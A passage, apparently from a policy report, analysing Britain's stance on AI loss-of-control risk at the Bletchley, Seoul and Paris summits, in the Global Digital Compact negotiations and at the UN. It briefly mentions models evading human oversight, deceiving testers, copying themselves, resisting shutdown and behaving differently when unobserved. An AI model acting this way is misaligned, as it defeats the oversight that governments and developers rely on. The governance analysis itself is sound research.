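Britain's defenders can reply that a small meeting got results a large one might not have. China, whose ambassador had attacked "exclusive small clubs" in July, attended this one alongside the United States. The Chinese government sent representatives, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent were on the guest list. Formal preparations began in early September, so agreement took about two months. The Global Digital Compact took about seventeen months from Britain's submission to the Compact's adoption. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Compact, because it covered far more subjects and Bletchley's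 vague wording was quicker to agree.

The reply is fairly convincing for the Declaration. That document was not binding, and only a few countries could build a frontier model in 2023, so having China and the United States accept the same description of the risk mattered more than many additional signatures. The reply is less convincing for the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries and the European Union agreed that day with ten companies on a plan to test new models before and after release. The group did not include China or any country from Africa or Latin America. The governments planned to share results with countries where a model would be used, but only where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". States that took no part in the tests would therefore depend on those running them to decide what to share.

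### The scientific report

All the countries at Bletchley welcomed a British proposal for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who also sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, to chair it.

The UN took part through an advisory panel, to which the 30 invited countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN could each nominate a member. The UN nominated Amandeep Gill, Guterres's envoy on technology, and China nominated Yi Zeng, who had warned the Security Council of human extinction. Panel members advise the chair, Bengio, on the report's content and promote its findings at home. Because they do not write the report or approve it on behalf of their governments, Bengio can include findings that some governments dislike, but no government is obliged to endorse them.

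The AI Safety Institute, a British government body, provided the secretariat and named the UN's climate panel as its inspiration. The climate panel is open to every UN member, but membership of Bengio's panel was based on Britain's guest list for the summit. The interim report came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. Bengio worked with 100 experts on the first full version, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). By then governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact to create a UN Scientific Panel with a similar job and a wider membership.

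### The institute and the network

At the summit Britain launched the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and kept Ian Hogarth as its chair. Its first task was to prepare to test the models companies would release in 2024. In the Chair's Summary the UK government gave it a remit that ranged from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all", including loss of control. According to techUK's *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit*, by May 2024 the institute had recruited more than 30 technical researchers, opened an office in San Francisco and released Inspect, a software tool for evaluating models.

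On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all forms of misuse. It also announced a team on criminal misuse and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*, described this as a significant change and noted that the institute's original concerns had included humanity losing control of a superintelligence.

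Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, denied that the work would change, telling Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is not quite right about bias, which Britain had included in the remit at Bletchley. Loss of control remained in the remit, but less prominently. Near the end of his statement, Kyle cited Bengio's report for the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and said the institute would be critical to dealing with them. The headline "drops AI safety focus" therefore overstates the change, though a reader of the press release alone would not have learned that the institute still worked on loss of control.

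Other governments set up similar bodies, and in November 2024 they formed a network in San Francisco. The Canadian government's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists the members as Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and China was again absent. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name as well. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

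### Seoul: clearer wording without China

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit, held partly online on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its ministers described loss of control more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including by getting round safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, and copying or adapting itself without permission. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) reproduces this passage from the Ministerial Statement.

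"Propensity" is an important addition because testing only what a model can do doesn't show what it tends to do unprompted. A model that can escape but never tries is much less dangerous than one that tries. The ministers also wrote of preventing "misuse or misalignment", so the second term from Dowden's list was now in an agreed text.

Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the statement. China took part in the discussions in person, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it as a signatory. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are not listed either. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The release does not explain why China is missing from the list. The sharper wording may have been an obstacle, but China had spoken of "risks beyond human control" at the Security Council, so other parts of the statement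 could equally have been the problem.

For the next summit, in France, the ministers hoped to have proposals on the level at which a model's risks would become severe. Sixteen companies, including at least one from China, made voluntary safety commitments at Seoul.

The Seoul texts have closer links to the UN than the Bletchley Declaration had six months earlier. In their own declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union welcomed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI and the talks on the Compact, and looked forward to the advisory body's final report. Guterres addressed this summit too and complained, China Daily reported, that companies were still deploying AI with little oversight or accountability. ITU, a UN agency, later described the series that began at Bletchley as a major gathering for setting norms on AI in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

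### Paris: Britain declines to sign

France hosted the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, in February 2025 and widened its subject. According to the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, fifty-eight states, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the final statement. They gave priority to access, jobs, energy use and competition. On safety, they praised Bletchley and Seoul, noted the companies' earlier commitments and promised to keep working on information integrity and transparency. The statement does not include the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped for, or mention people losing control of AI.

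| Text | Signatories | China | Britain | Closest wording to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | "unintended issues of control" |
| Bletchley testing plan, November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU, with 10 companies | No | Yes | None |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | Yes | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | "evade human oversight" |
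| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | No | None |

Britain and the United States both refused to sign. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a British spokesperson as saying that the statement did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* reports that Downing Street added that the text did not reflect British positions on "opportunity and security". Downing Street denied following the Trump administration, whose vice-president, JD Vance, had told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. Twycross (2025), a minister answering a House of Lords question, repeated the spokesperson's two reasons in July and said that Britain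 had agreed with much of the statement.

The objection about national security has some basis, since the text doesn't address the subject. The objection about global governance is less convincing. The signatories reaffirmed their support for a UN Scientific Panel and a UN dialogue on AI, both of which Britain had accepted in the Global Digital Compact five months earlier. This is more definite than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reports that Jeni Tennison of the campaign group Connected by Data wondered whether Britain was just trying to stay on good terms with Trump and American investors.

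The government's stated reasons for refusing to sign the Paris statement did not include loss of control, though a Downing Street spokesman said that safety had to be "baked into AI from the outset". Britain could also have objected that the statement neglected frontier risk. Gaia Marcus, the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, criticised it for failing to build on the safety commitments of the earlier summits. Four other Bletchley signatories are also missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

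## The Global Digital Compact talks: what Britain asked for and what the text says

Britain began the Global Digital Compact talks in April 2023 by asking governments not to create new UN structures, but it later accepted a Compact that included a UN Scientific Panel and a UN dialogue on AI. In 2025 it refused to sign the Paris statement, which supported both. The Compact talks were open to every member state and continued after the Bletchley summit, so Britain had a chance to get a UN text to address the risk of losing control of AI, but the public record contains little sign that it tried.

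### The British submission of April 2023

The UN invited written contributions in April 2023 and received more than 400, from over 6,000 entities, according to UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024). Britain's submission is dated 28 April, a month after its White Paper on AI and nearly six weeks before Sunak announced the summit.

AI is the tenth of eleven sections in the UK government's *Contribution to the Global Digital Compact* (2023). The officials who wrote it began with the benefits, such as faster medical research and better climate science, and called good conditions for innovation "a societal imperative". They also wanted safeguards for human rights, security and democratic values, partly because these would build public trust and business confidence and so help AI to spread. Their main requests were that the Compact should:

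- champion the potential of AI for growth and development;
- reaffirm that states must protect human rights, and companies respect them, when they use AI;
- encourage training for women, girls and minority groups;
- promote a "secure-by-design" approach to new technologies;
- help countries share practical tools for measuring how trustworthy an AI system is;
- manage the risks of AI in the particular settings where people use it, with emphasis on bias and discrimination;
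- leave lethal autonomous weapons to the government experts who were already discussing them.

The list does not include loss of control. The closest the officials came was to say that secure design was meant "to promote safety and predictability". Cleverly used almost the same words in July, when he told the Security Council that AI should be "safe and predictable by design", so his phrase probably came from existing British technology policy and not from a new concern about frontier AI.

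The request to manage risks setting by setting repeats the White Paper's approach, which works much better for bias than for loss of control. A health regulator can check whether a diagnostic program works equally well for men and women. But if a general-purpose model copied itself to outside computers, the danger would be much the same whether a hospital or a bank had been using it. The model might also escape from the developer's own laboratory before it had any users to regulate.

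British officials also told the UN about the White Paper's proposed central risk function, which would "monitor and identify emerging risks". The White Paper had given existential risks as an example, but the officials did not mention them anywhere in their submission.

The date largely explains this. Sunak had not yet met the heads of the AI companies, and the public statement on extinction was still a month away. The submission is therefore good evidence of British policy before it changed in May and June 2023, but not of what Britain wanted later.

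Britain was firmer about institutions. It asked the drafters of the Compact to "avoid creating new structures" and not to repeat work already under way at the UN, since this would complicate "an already crowded landscape". It wanted cyber security left out entirely for the same reason, although AI-assisted cyberattacks were among the frontier risks it described to the Security Council three months later. But it suggested that the Compact could act as a "knowledge hub", and that the UN could try out a data-sharing hub to give verified researchers access to good-quality data.

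### What Britain said before and after the zero draft

Governments discussed AI at a special session on 25 May 2023, the day after Sunak met the company heads in Downing Street. The Danish speaker wanted "ambitious and thoughtful regulation" to protect people from harmful use of it, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global Digital Compact deep dive on AI and emerging technologies*.

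The next opportunity came on 12 February 2024, three months after Bletchley. The talks' co-facilitators, ambassadors Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, opened a round of consultations in which each country had three minutes to speak. Britain appears to have asked for AI systems that were secure, ethical and reliable. It also wanted an inclusive, evidence-based understanding of AI risks, and offered its AI Safety Summit as one source to draw on.

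This account comes from Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders* (2024), a summary that software generated from the recording. The software wrote "G-PAY" for what was almost certainly GPAI, the Global Partnership on AI, and in one place described Uganda as speaking for "the G7 nations" instead of the G77. The UN's recording is therefore the authoritative source for what Britain said.

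If the summary is right, Britain did mention the summit to the Compact's negotiators but told them little. A call for evidence about "AI risks" could have referred to biased hiring software as easily as to the "unintended issues of control" and "catastrophic" harm that the signatories at Bletchley had written about.

On 29 February the co-facilitators asked for comments on an outline of the Compact. They had temporarily left the AI chapter empty because of "ongoing UN discussions". The United States was then seeking support for its own General Assembly resolution on AI. Uganda, speaking for the G77 and China, objected that such discussions "should not pre-empt" the Compact.

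Britain did not mention AI that day. According to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), the British speaker asked for a "clear, succinct, and direct" text that referred to human rights law, responsible innovation and equal participation. The speaker also wanted the preamble to cover both the potential of digital technology and the need to reduce its risks. Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024), which sorts the statements by topic, lists Britain under human rights law, equality and the use of existing institutions, but not under AI.

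The empty chapter only partly excuses Britain, since many other delegations discussed AI anyway. Latvia, on behalf of the three Baltic states, asked for "human oversight that safeguards human control and decision-making". Costa Rica went furthest, in a joint statement with the Dominican Republic. It wanted the Compact to separate "safe, well-tested" models from "unsafe, uncertain" ones, and pointed out that no multilateral framework existed for deciding "whether and how to develop advanced technologies". This is closer to the concerns behind the Bletchley summit than anything Britain is known to have said in the talks, although neither Costa Rica nor the Dominican Republic was a signatory there. Still, a three-minute statement is weak evidence of a government's whole position, and Britain may have covered AI in written comments, which delegations could submit until 8 March.

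There appears to be no public record of what Britain thought of the AI chapter after the co-facilitators wrote it. The closest is a statement to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva, made eight months after Bletchley, while Sunak was still prime minister. In the UK government's *UN Human Rights Council 56*, the British speaker said the Compact should reinforce that international law and human rights law apply online, and should champion the positive potential of digital technology. Britain had asked for both in April 2023, so its public priorities for the Compact had hardly changed.

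### From the zero draft to the adopted text

The co-facilitators, Eneström and Milambo, issued the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) on 1 April 2024. Governments began their first reading on 12 April, according to IISD's *Global Digital Compact zero draft outlines objectives, ways to achieve them* (2024). A revised text followed on 15 May. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) notes that the AI chapter now aimed to "enhance international governance" of emerging technologies rather than to "govern" them. The co-facilitators issued another revision on 26 June, and the General Assembly adopted the final version on 22 September.

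| Subject | Zero draft, 1 April | Revision of 26 June | Adopted text, 22 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New risks for humanity" | Opens the AI chapter | Not in the AI chapter | In the preamble to the whole Compact |
| Human oversight | Absent | "Robust human oversight" of AI | In the preamble, the principles and the AI chapter |
| Military AI | Outside the standards that the dialogue would promote | Outside the AI efforts that governments recognise | Outside the whole Compact |
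| AI safety summits and institutes | Both named | Neither named | Neither named |
| Common safety standards and risk management | Governments should harmonise them | Governments should make them interoperable | Governments will share best practices |
| Reports of the UN Scientific Panel | Every six months, with early warning if necessary | Yearly | No interval given |
| Role of the UN in governing AI | "Central" | "Critical" | "Important" |

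None of the three versions of the AI chapter mentions loss of control, misalignment or catastrophic harm. The Bletchley signatories had accepted stronger language ten months before the Compact was adopted, but for the Compact they had to reach agreement with some 165 other governments, most of which had not taken part in the summit.

The sentence about "new risks for humanity" remains in the adopted text but means less there. In the zero draft, it introduced the AI chapter, and some of the risks were described as "yet unknown". In the adopted text, it is in the preamble, where it applies to every emerging technology, and the risks are "not yet fully known". The AI chapter now deals with risks to "sustainable development and the well-being and rights of individuals". That wording covers a person who loses a job or a loan because of a faulty program. It could also cover a disaster that harmed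 everyone, but nothing in it would prompt a reader to think of one.

The most important addition is the phrase "human oversight", which is missing from the zero draft and appears three times in the adopted text. In the preamble, governments recognise the need to "ensure human oversight of technology". In the principles, they promise "effective human oversight" of a technology from "pre-design" through testing and use to decommissioning. In the AI chapter, they commit to promoting "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems.

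The principle on oversight is as close as the Compact comes to addressing loss of control, and the two ideas overlap. Oversight usually means a person can check what a system is doing and step in, as when an official reviews a computer's decision to stop someone's benefits. People have lost control when stepping in no longer works. A government that took the word "robust" seriously could ask a developer to prove that it can shut a model down even if the model resists. It could ask for this proof before release, because the principle covers development and testing as well as use.

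However, the negotiators treated oversight as something people might neglect, not something a machine might defeat. They linked it to human rights, development and compliance with international law. Ministers at the Seoul summit in May 2024, by contrast, had warned of models that might "evade human oversight". The Compact's negotiators added their phrase between 1 April and 26 June, a period that included the summit, so one text may have influenced the other. But the Baltic states had already asked for human oversight in February, the phrase was common in discussions of AI policy, and no source credits Britain with it.

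The exclusion of military subjects widened with each version. In the zero draft it applied only to the standards that a new dialogue on AI would promote. By September governments had confined the entire Compact to "the non-military domain". This suited Britain, which had asked in April 2023 for autonomous weapons to be excluded, though it is not known who proposed the wider exclusion. The change moderately weakens the Compact's coverage of loss-of-control risk. The Compact still covers most frontier models because they are commercial products, but a government could argue that it does not apply to a model its armed forces have adapted for their own use.

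The negotiators also removed a reference to peace and security from a passage on disinformation. In the zero draft, and still in June, the passage included the risks that digital technologies create for international peace and security, a connection Cleverly had made at the Security Council. The adopted version mentions only harm to individuals, societies, human rights and development.

The removal of the reference to the summits affected Britain most directly. Under the zero draft, the new dialogue would have included experts from "government AI safety institutes" and promoted standards developed through "national AI Safety Summits and related international processes". The word "national" is odd for a meeting at which 28 countries signed a declaration, but it fits the complaint that one government had chosen who attended. Few countries had a safety institute in April 2024, so a dialogue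 built around the institutes would have given those few a special position, while the G77 and China were asking for equal participation by all countries. That may be why both references had been removed by 26 June, though the drafts do not show who objected.

In their place, governments recognised "international, regional, national and multi-stakeholder efforts" to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy. This description covers the Bletchley and Seoul summits, China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the G7's Hiroshima process. The zero draft had "industry" where the adopted text has "multi-stakeholder". UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI is the only AI framework the adopted chapter names.

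Two further deletions matter for frontier risk. In June, governments still planned to support interoperable "safety standards as well as risk management". In the adopted text, they promise instead to share best practices and promote "common understanding", though they call on technical standards organisations to uphold safety. Sharing practices is useful, but it doesn't commit anyone to a minimum level of safety, and people everywhere could suffer if the least careful developer lost control of a model.

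The UN Scientific Panel's early-warning role also disappeared from the text. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, had welcomed that role in April, calling the idea of a panel that would serve as "an early warning system at the global level" timely (South Centre, 2024). Early warning would have been particularly useful for loss-of-control risks, because a model might develop the ability to copy itself or deceive its testers within months, and governments would want to know before the next scheduled report.

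### New multilateralism, but no new UN bodies

Dowden called for a "new form of multilateralism" in September 2023, five months after British officials had asked the UN to avoid new structures. The two positions can be reconciled because Britain wanted more international cooperation on AI that included companies and experts, while a new UN body would probably answer to governments alone. In its April submission, the UK government argued that digital technology "challenges state-centric governance models" and suggested that companies, engineers and campaigners might help to draft the Compact.

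Britain also argued that new bodies would duplicate existing work. Every new body needs staff and money, and delegations have to attend its meetings, which is hardest for small countries. Like Russia's similar complaint at the Security Council, this argument holds for autonomous weapons and cyber security but not for loss of control, which no UN body was studying. Britain in effect admitted this gap when it set up a summit, an institute and an international scientific report to fill it.

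Britain could have defended its position better by pointing out that work outside the UN moved faster. The scientists led by Yoshua Bengio published their interim report in May 2024, while diplomats were still negotiating the terms of a UN panel. This supports acting outside the UN first, but it does not show that the UN should have no panel of its own later.

The G77 and China first addressed who would take part. On 29 February Uganda asked for "inclusive and equal participation by all countries" in governing AI and a "vital leading role by the UN". It also wanted technology transfer, training and finance for developing countries. China called the UN "the main channel" for AI governance. Kenya had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit but still said the UN "must have the primary role". El Salvador wanted a coordinated mechanism for governing AI, with developing countries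 fully involved.

Their case is strong on legitimacy because, as Ghana had told the Security Council, every country has a stake in the rules for AI. It is weaker as a plan for keeping frontier models under control. Uganda's statement for the group was mostly about access to technology and did not mention loss of control. A UN body that followed those priorities might spend most of its time on training and data centres, which many of its members need more urgently than work on frontier risk. In that case, Britain would have brought frontier risk before more countries, but the risk would get less attention.

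Reservations about creating new bodies came from both rich and poor countries. Digital Watch lists the G77 and China, the European Union, Russia, India, the United States and Britain among those who wanted to build on existing institutions or avoid duplication. Malaysia, a G77 member, preferred to use an existing UN review of the information society rather than create new institutions. The G77 specifically opposed new mechanisms for reviewing the Compact's progress, but made an exception for AI.

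The United States and Russia objected most bluntly to creating new bodies, for different reasons. The American speaker did "not support mandating new institutions", such as the Digital Cooperation Forum, a yearly review meeting that Guterres had proposed. Bangladesh supported the forum. The Russian speaker disagreed with setting up "supranational bodies to regulate AI", which he considered an attempt by the leading technology powers to protect their advantage. Britain was milder, saying that decisions on how to carry out the Compact needed "further reflection" and should use the UN's existing mechanisms.

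The opponents of new bodies had some success. CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available* lists several mechanisms that the co-facilitators had proposed in April, including a human rights advisory service, a scientific panel, an annual dialogue on AI and a new office in the UN Secretariat. They had also proposed a fund for AI in developing countries, with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. By September their proposals had changed as follows:

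- The UN's human rights office would continue to give advice, but within its existing mandate and with voluntary funding.
- Guterres would suggest options for voluntary financing of AI training and infrastructure, in place of the fund.
- He would submit a proposal for the new office.
- The dialogue on AI would take place "in the margins of existing" UN conferences, and the word "annual" had gone.
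- The UN Scientific Panel remained, with fewer details about its work.

Britain therefore got a leaner set of institutions than the co-facilitators had first proposed, but more than it had asked for in April 2023. Its influence is impossible to separate from that of the United States and others who wanted the same thing. Labour was in office by the time the Compact was adopted, and it did not treat the new bodies as a defeat. In the UK government's *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, a speech to the Security Council that December, the British speaker counted the Compact as part of the "significant progress" that countries had made together on AI.

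### The advisory body and the UN Scientific Panel

The UN already had experts working on the same questions. Guterres had launched his High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, a week before Bletchley, to recommend how the world should govern AI. Several delegations expected the Compact to use the body's findings. Singapore, speaking for a group of small states, referred to the body's interim report in February 2024, and the G77 and China said its final report could supply "important recommendations".

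The co-facilitators had to write their zero draft before the experts had finished. In *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024), the British human rights organisation Global Partners Digital agreed in principle that the UN could perform useful functions in governing AI, but warned the negotiators "not to pre-empt the outcomes" of the advisory body's work. The experts published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, only days before the Assembly adopted the Compact. They too recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue, so the early start did little harm on those points. On funding, under the Compact, Guterres must take account of the experts' recommendation of a global fund.

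In the Compact, governments promised an independent panel with "balanced geographic representation" that would assess the impact, risks and opportunities of AI. They left its size, membership and working methods to later negotiations. The panel would draw on "existing national, regional and international initiatives", so it could use the Bengio report.

Negotiators began with a new zero draft in spring 2025, this time for the resolution that would set up both bodies. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a dialogue with two chairs, who would choose the topics for each yearly meeting and summarise it. Governments would not have to negotiate the wording of the chairs' summary, but it would not commit them to anything, much like the British briefing at the Security Council in July 2023. The UN's technology office, the International Telecommunication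 Union and UNESCO would help to provide the secretariat, which partly met the concern about duplication because the staff would come largely from existing organisations. The draft also provided for a review of both bodies during the Assembly's 2027–28 session, when governments review the Compact as a whole.

The General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The Compact's description of the panel does not require its members to study loss of control, but the word "risk" is broad enough to let them. They can also examine evidence that the negotiators did not have to consider, such as tests in which models resist being shut down. The panel can bring the subject before every UN member without first getting 193 governments to agree on wording, which Britain had not managed to do in the Compact.

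## Resolutions and statements in 2024: whether Britain kept raising the risk

While diplomats were negotiating the Compact, the General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and the other by China. Britain co-sponsored both, and neither names loss of control or catastrophic risk. British speakers also did not mention these risks at the Human Rights Council in July 2024, in the general debate that September or at the Security Council's AI meeting in December.

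Most of these texts mention "risks" of some kind, but this section considers only the risk that people might be unable to direct, correct or stop an AI system. A text states this risk if it describes it explicitly, and implies it if it suggests the danger without naming it, as a reference to superintelligence might. Otherwise the risk is absent.

### The American resolution of March 2024

Britain was one of 55 original sponsors of the American draft that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024 as *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*. The resolution covers only civilian AI and treats it mainly as a means of reaching the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets on poverty, health and other matters that governments set for 2030. It lists what could follow if people design or use AI improperly or maliciously: slower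 development, wider digital divides, discrimination, false information, breaches of privacy, "accidents" and worse threats from malicious actors. It does not mention loss of control. "Accidents" might include a model escaping its developer, but the word also covers driverless car crashes, and nothing in the text suggests that the sponsors had an escaped model in mind.

Some passages could still help a government worried about frontier AI. The resolution encourages states to have AI tested for risks before it is deployed, which is close to what Britain had arranged with the companies at Bletchley. It also calls on states to stop using any system that is "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". An uncontrollable system would presumably fit that description. But people can stop using a system only if they still control it, and the provision does not cover development,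 when a frontier model might first escape. The resolution gives a person reviewing an automated decision as its example of human oversight.

The resolution takes note of work by UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and Guterres's advisory body, but it does not mention the Bletchley summit, held less than five months earlier. Yet of the 28 countries that had signed the Bletchley Declaration, all except Rwanda co-sponsored the American text, according to the UN General Assembly's record of sponsors. By signing it, they had already accepted that frontier AI could cause "catastrophic" harm and raise "unintended issues of control". The omission is therefore weak evidence of what these governments believed. The Americans probably left the summit out because they wanted a text on development that every member state could accept, and they consulted more than 120 countries to get one.

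American officials used stronger language in their own speeches. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* reports that the US representative, introducing the resolution, referred to the "existential challenges" of AI, though the example that followed was AI-generated content in elections. Vice President Kamala Harris went further in a statement welcoming the resolution's adoption without a vote. She wanted governments to address everything "from catastrophic risks to all of humanity" to bias against individuals. A legal commentary, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), quotes her remark and points out that the resolution itself creates no rules, starts no treaty talks and proposes no form of international governance.

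The UN's account of the meeting reports no British speech on the resolution. The nearest thing to a British explanation came a week earlier, when the United States read out a statement on behalf of itself and 54 co-sponsors, including Britain. The statement, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), argues that AI could help with poverty, health, food, climate, energy and education, and that consensus would spread the benefits. It says AI should be safe but names no dangers.

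### The Chinese resolution of July 2024

The Assembly adopted the Chinese text on 1 July 2024, again without a vote and three days before the British general election. China and 27 other countries had introduced it. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) lists Britain among the sponsors who joined later, along with the United States and Russia. Capacity-building here means the training, equipment and finance that developing countries need to build and use AI themselves.

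China's text has even less on risk than the American one. The American text lists the consequences of improper or malicious design and use. China's repeats that phrase but says only that these "could pose potential risks and challenges", and it does not mention loss of control.

In one passage that does bear on frontier AI, the UN General Assembly notes both the benefits and the "potential risks" of open models, which anyone can download and change. A developer who discovers that such a model resists correction cannot recall the copies. But the resolution gives no examples of the risks, and a diplomat would more naturally think of criminals using the model than of danger from the model itself.

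Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, called the two resolutions complementary, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He also said China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI. The Chinese resolution asks for a "non-discriminatory business environment", and Fu complained that planned American limits on investment in Chinese AI did not foster one. But the United States had co-sponsored the text, so Britain took little diplomatic risk by joining. Britain appears not to have published an explanation of its position on either resolution.

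### Human rights and trade in Geneva

The British speech at the Human Rights Council came out the next day, 2 July. The speaker discussed a report on new technologies by the UN's human rights office, but did not mention AI by name or the Bletchley summit. The speaker instead promoted another meeting the UK government had hosted in 2023, at the Wilton Park conference centre. Participants had recommended that governments, businesses and civil society map the human rights risks of new technologies and decide which to deal with first.

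That method works well when a technology is already harming people, since investigators can find the victims and ask what went wrong. It is less suited to loss of control, where there may be no victims until it is too late to correct the system. A human rights lawyer could still connect loss of control to the right to life, which a catastrophe would violate on a very large scale, but the British speaker did not.

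Simon Manley, the ambassador in Geneva, did mention the summit two months later, by which time Labour was in office. Manley (2024), in *Presidential discussion on new technologies, AI and the digital divide*, said that governments were struggling to regulate a technology that "develops exponentially", and that Britain was proud to have helped start the discussion with its AI Safety Summit. He did not say what dangers the summit had discussed, and he did not mention loss of control. The rest of his short speech was about human rights and the digital divide, and he hoped the Compact would strengthen the advice on rights that the UN gives to governments and others. A delegate who had not followed the summit could easily have thought that the summit had been about those subjects too.

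Britain made its firmest promise on frontier AI that autumn at the World Trade Organization, which is based in Geneva but is not a UN body. In *UK Statement at WTO AI Conference*, Baroness Jones, a technology minister, told delegates in November 2024 that Britain would soon introduce "highly targeted binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful systems. This went beyond Sunak's policy of not rushing to regulate. She argued that Britain should be prepared for a fast-moving technology, that developers needed certainty, and that rules would raise public trust and business confidence. Rules aimed at these companies bring frontier risk to mind, but her stated reasons at most implied loss of control.

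Jones also argued that "safety and growth" go hand in hand, because people will not use a technology they do not trust. This is a good argument for safety at a trade conference, but customers judge a product by what they can see. They may trust a model for years without knowing that it behaves differently when nobody is checking, so a company could win their trust and still lose control of the model.

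### Starmer's general debate speech

The new government's main theme in New York was the United Nations itself. David Lammy, then foreign secretary, introduced himself as "a committed multilateralist" in *A reformed multilateral system for peace and prosperity*, the national statement at the Summit of the Future. A few days later Starmer promised the General Assembly that Britain would return to "responsible global leadership".

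Starmer (2024), in *PM United Nations General Assembly Speech*, mentioned AI in only one sentence, saying that technologies like it "are being deployed for military use without agreed rules". The sentence came in a passage on the decline of arms control, directly after one on Iran's nuclear programme. He did not mention loss of control. Governments had excluded military uses of AI from the Compact, which they adopted four days before he spoke as part of the Pact he praised in the speech.

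A year earlier, from the same platform, Dowden had read out a warning that AI might cause human extinction. Starmer did use the word "existential", but about climate change.

### The Security Council, December 2023 to December 2024

British diplomats had begun describing the Bletchley summit more narrowly well before the election. On 19 December 2023, less than seven weeks after the summit, Council members held an informal meeting on AI and what Security Council Report lists as "hate speech, disinformation and misinformation". Mungo Woodifield, speaking for Sunak's government, said that states at the summit had recognised an urgent need to deal with AI's ability to produce deceptive content. The Declaration does cover this, but it was one of the issues Britain had originally wanted to leave to other forums. Woodifield also repeated Cleverly's four principles, including predictability "by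 design". He did not mention problems of control or catastrophic harm, which were the new parts of the Declaration.

Barbara Woodward, who had chaired part of the July 2023 meeting, described the summit in much the same way in October 2024, when the Council discussed how scientific advances affect peace. In *The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves as a force*, she said that states and other groups were already using AI to spread disinformation, and that Britain was countering it partly through "the AI Summit series". That name left out the word "safety", though France was about to hold the next summit without it. Woodward saw a larger role for the Council than Cleverly had, and wanted it to promote national, regional and international approaches to governing technologies with both civilian and military uses. Neither Woodward nor Cleverly mentioned loss of control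 in these speeches.

Britain's best opportunity to raise the risk came on 19 December 2024, when the Security Council held a meeting devoted to AI. The United States held the presidency, and its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired the meeting. Guterres warned that the technology was outpacing humanity's ability to govern it and asked for international guardrails without delay, according to the United Nations' *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024).

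Kariuki, speaking for Britain, paid tribute to Guterres for drawing attention to the risks and then took a different course. In the UK government's text of the speech, he says he will concentrate on peace and security, on "the opportunities AI presents in this field" and on sharing the benefits. He recognised in one sentence that AI could "escalate conflicts and cause harm", and the next sentence begins with "But". He then described:

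- better early warning of conflicts and better planning for emergencies;
- a paper that Britain was writing, at the request of the UN's peacekeeping department, on how missions could use AI;
- the Council of Europe's AI convention, which protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and which Britain had been among the first to sign;
- £58 million of British money for AI research laboratories in six African countries.

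These are practical contributions, and the peacekeeping paper continued a theme from Britain's 2023 concept note. None of them concerns loss of control, which does not appear anywhere in the speech.

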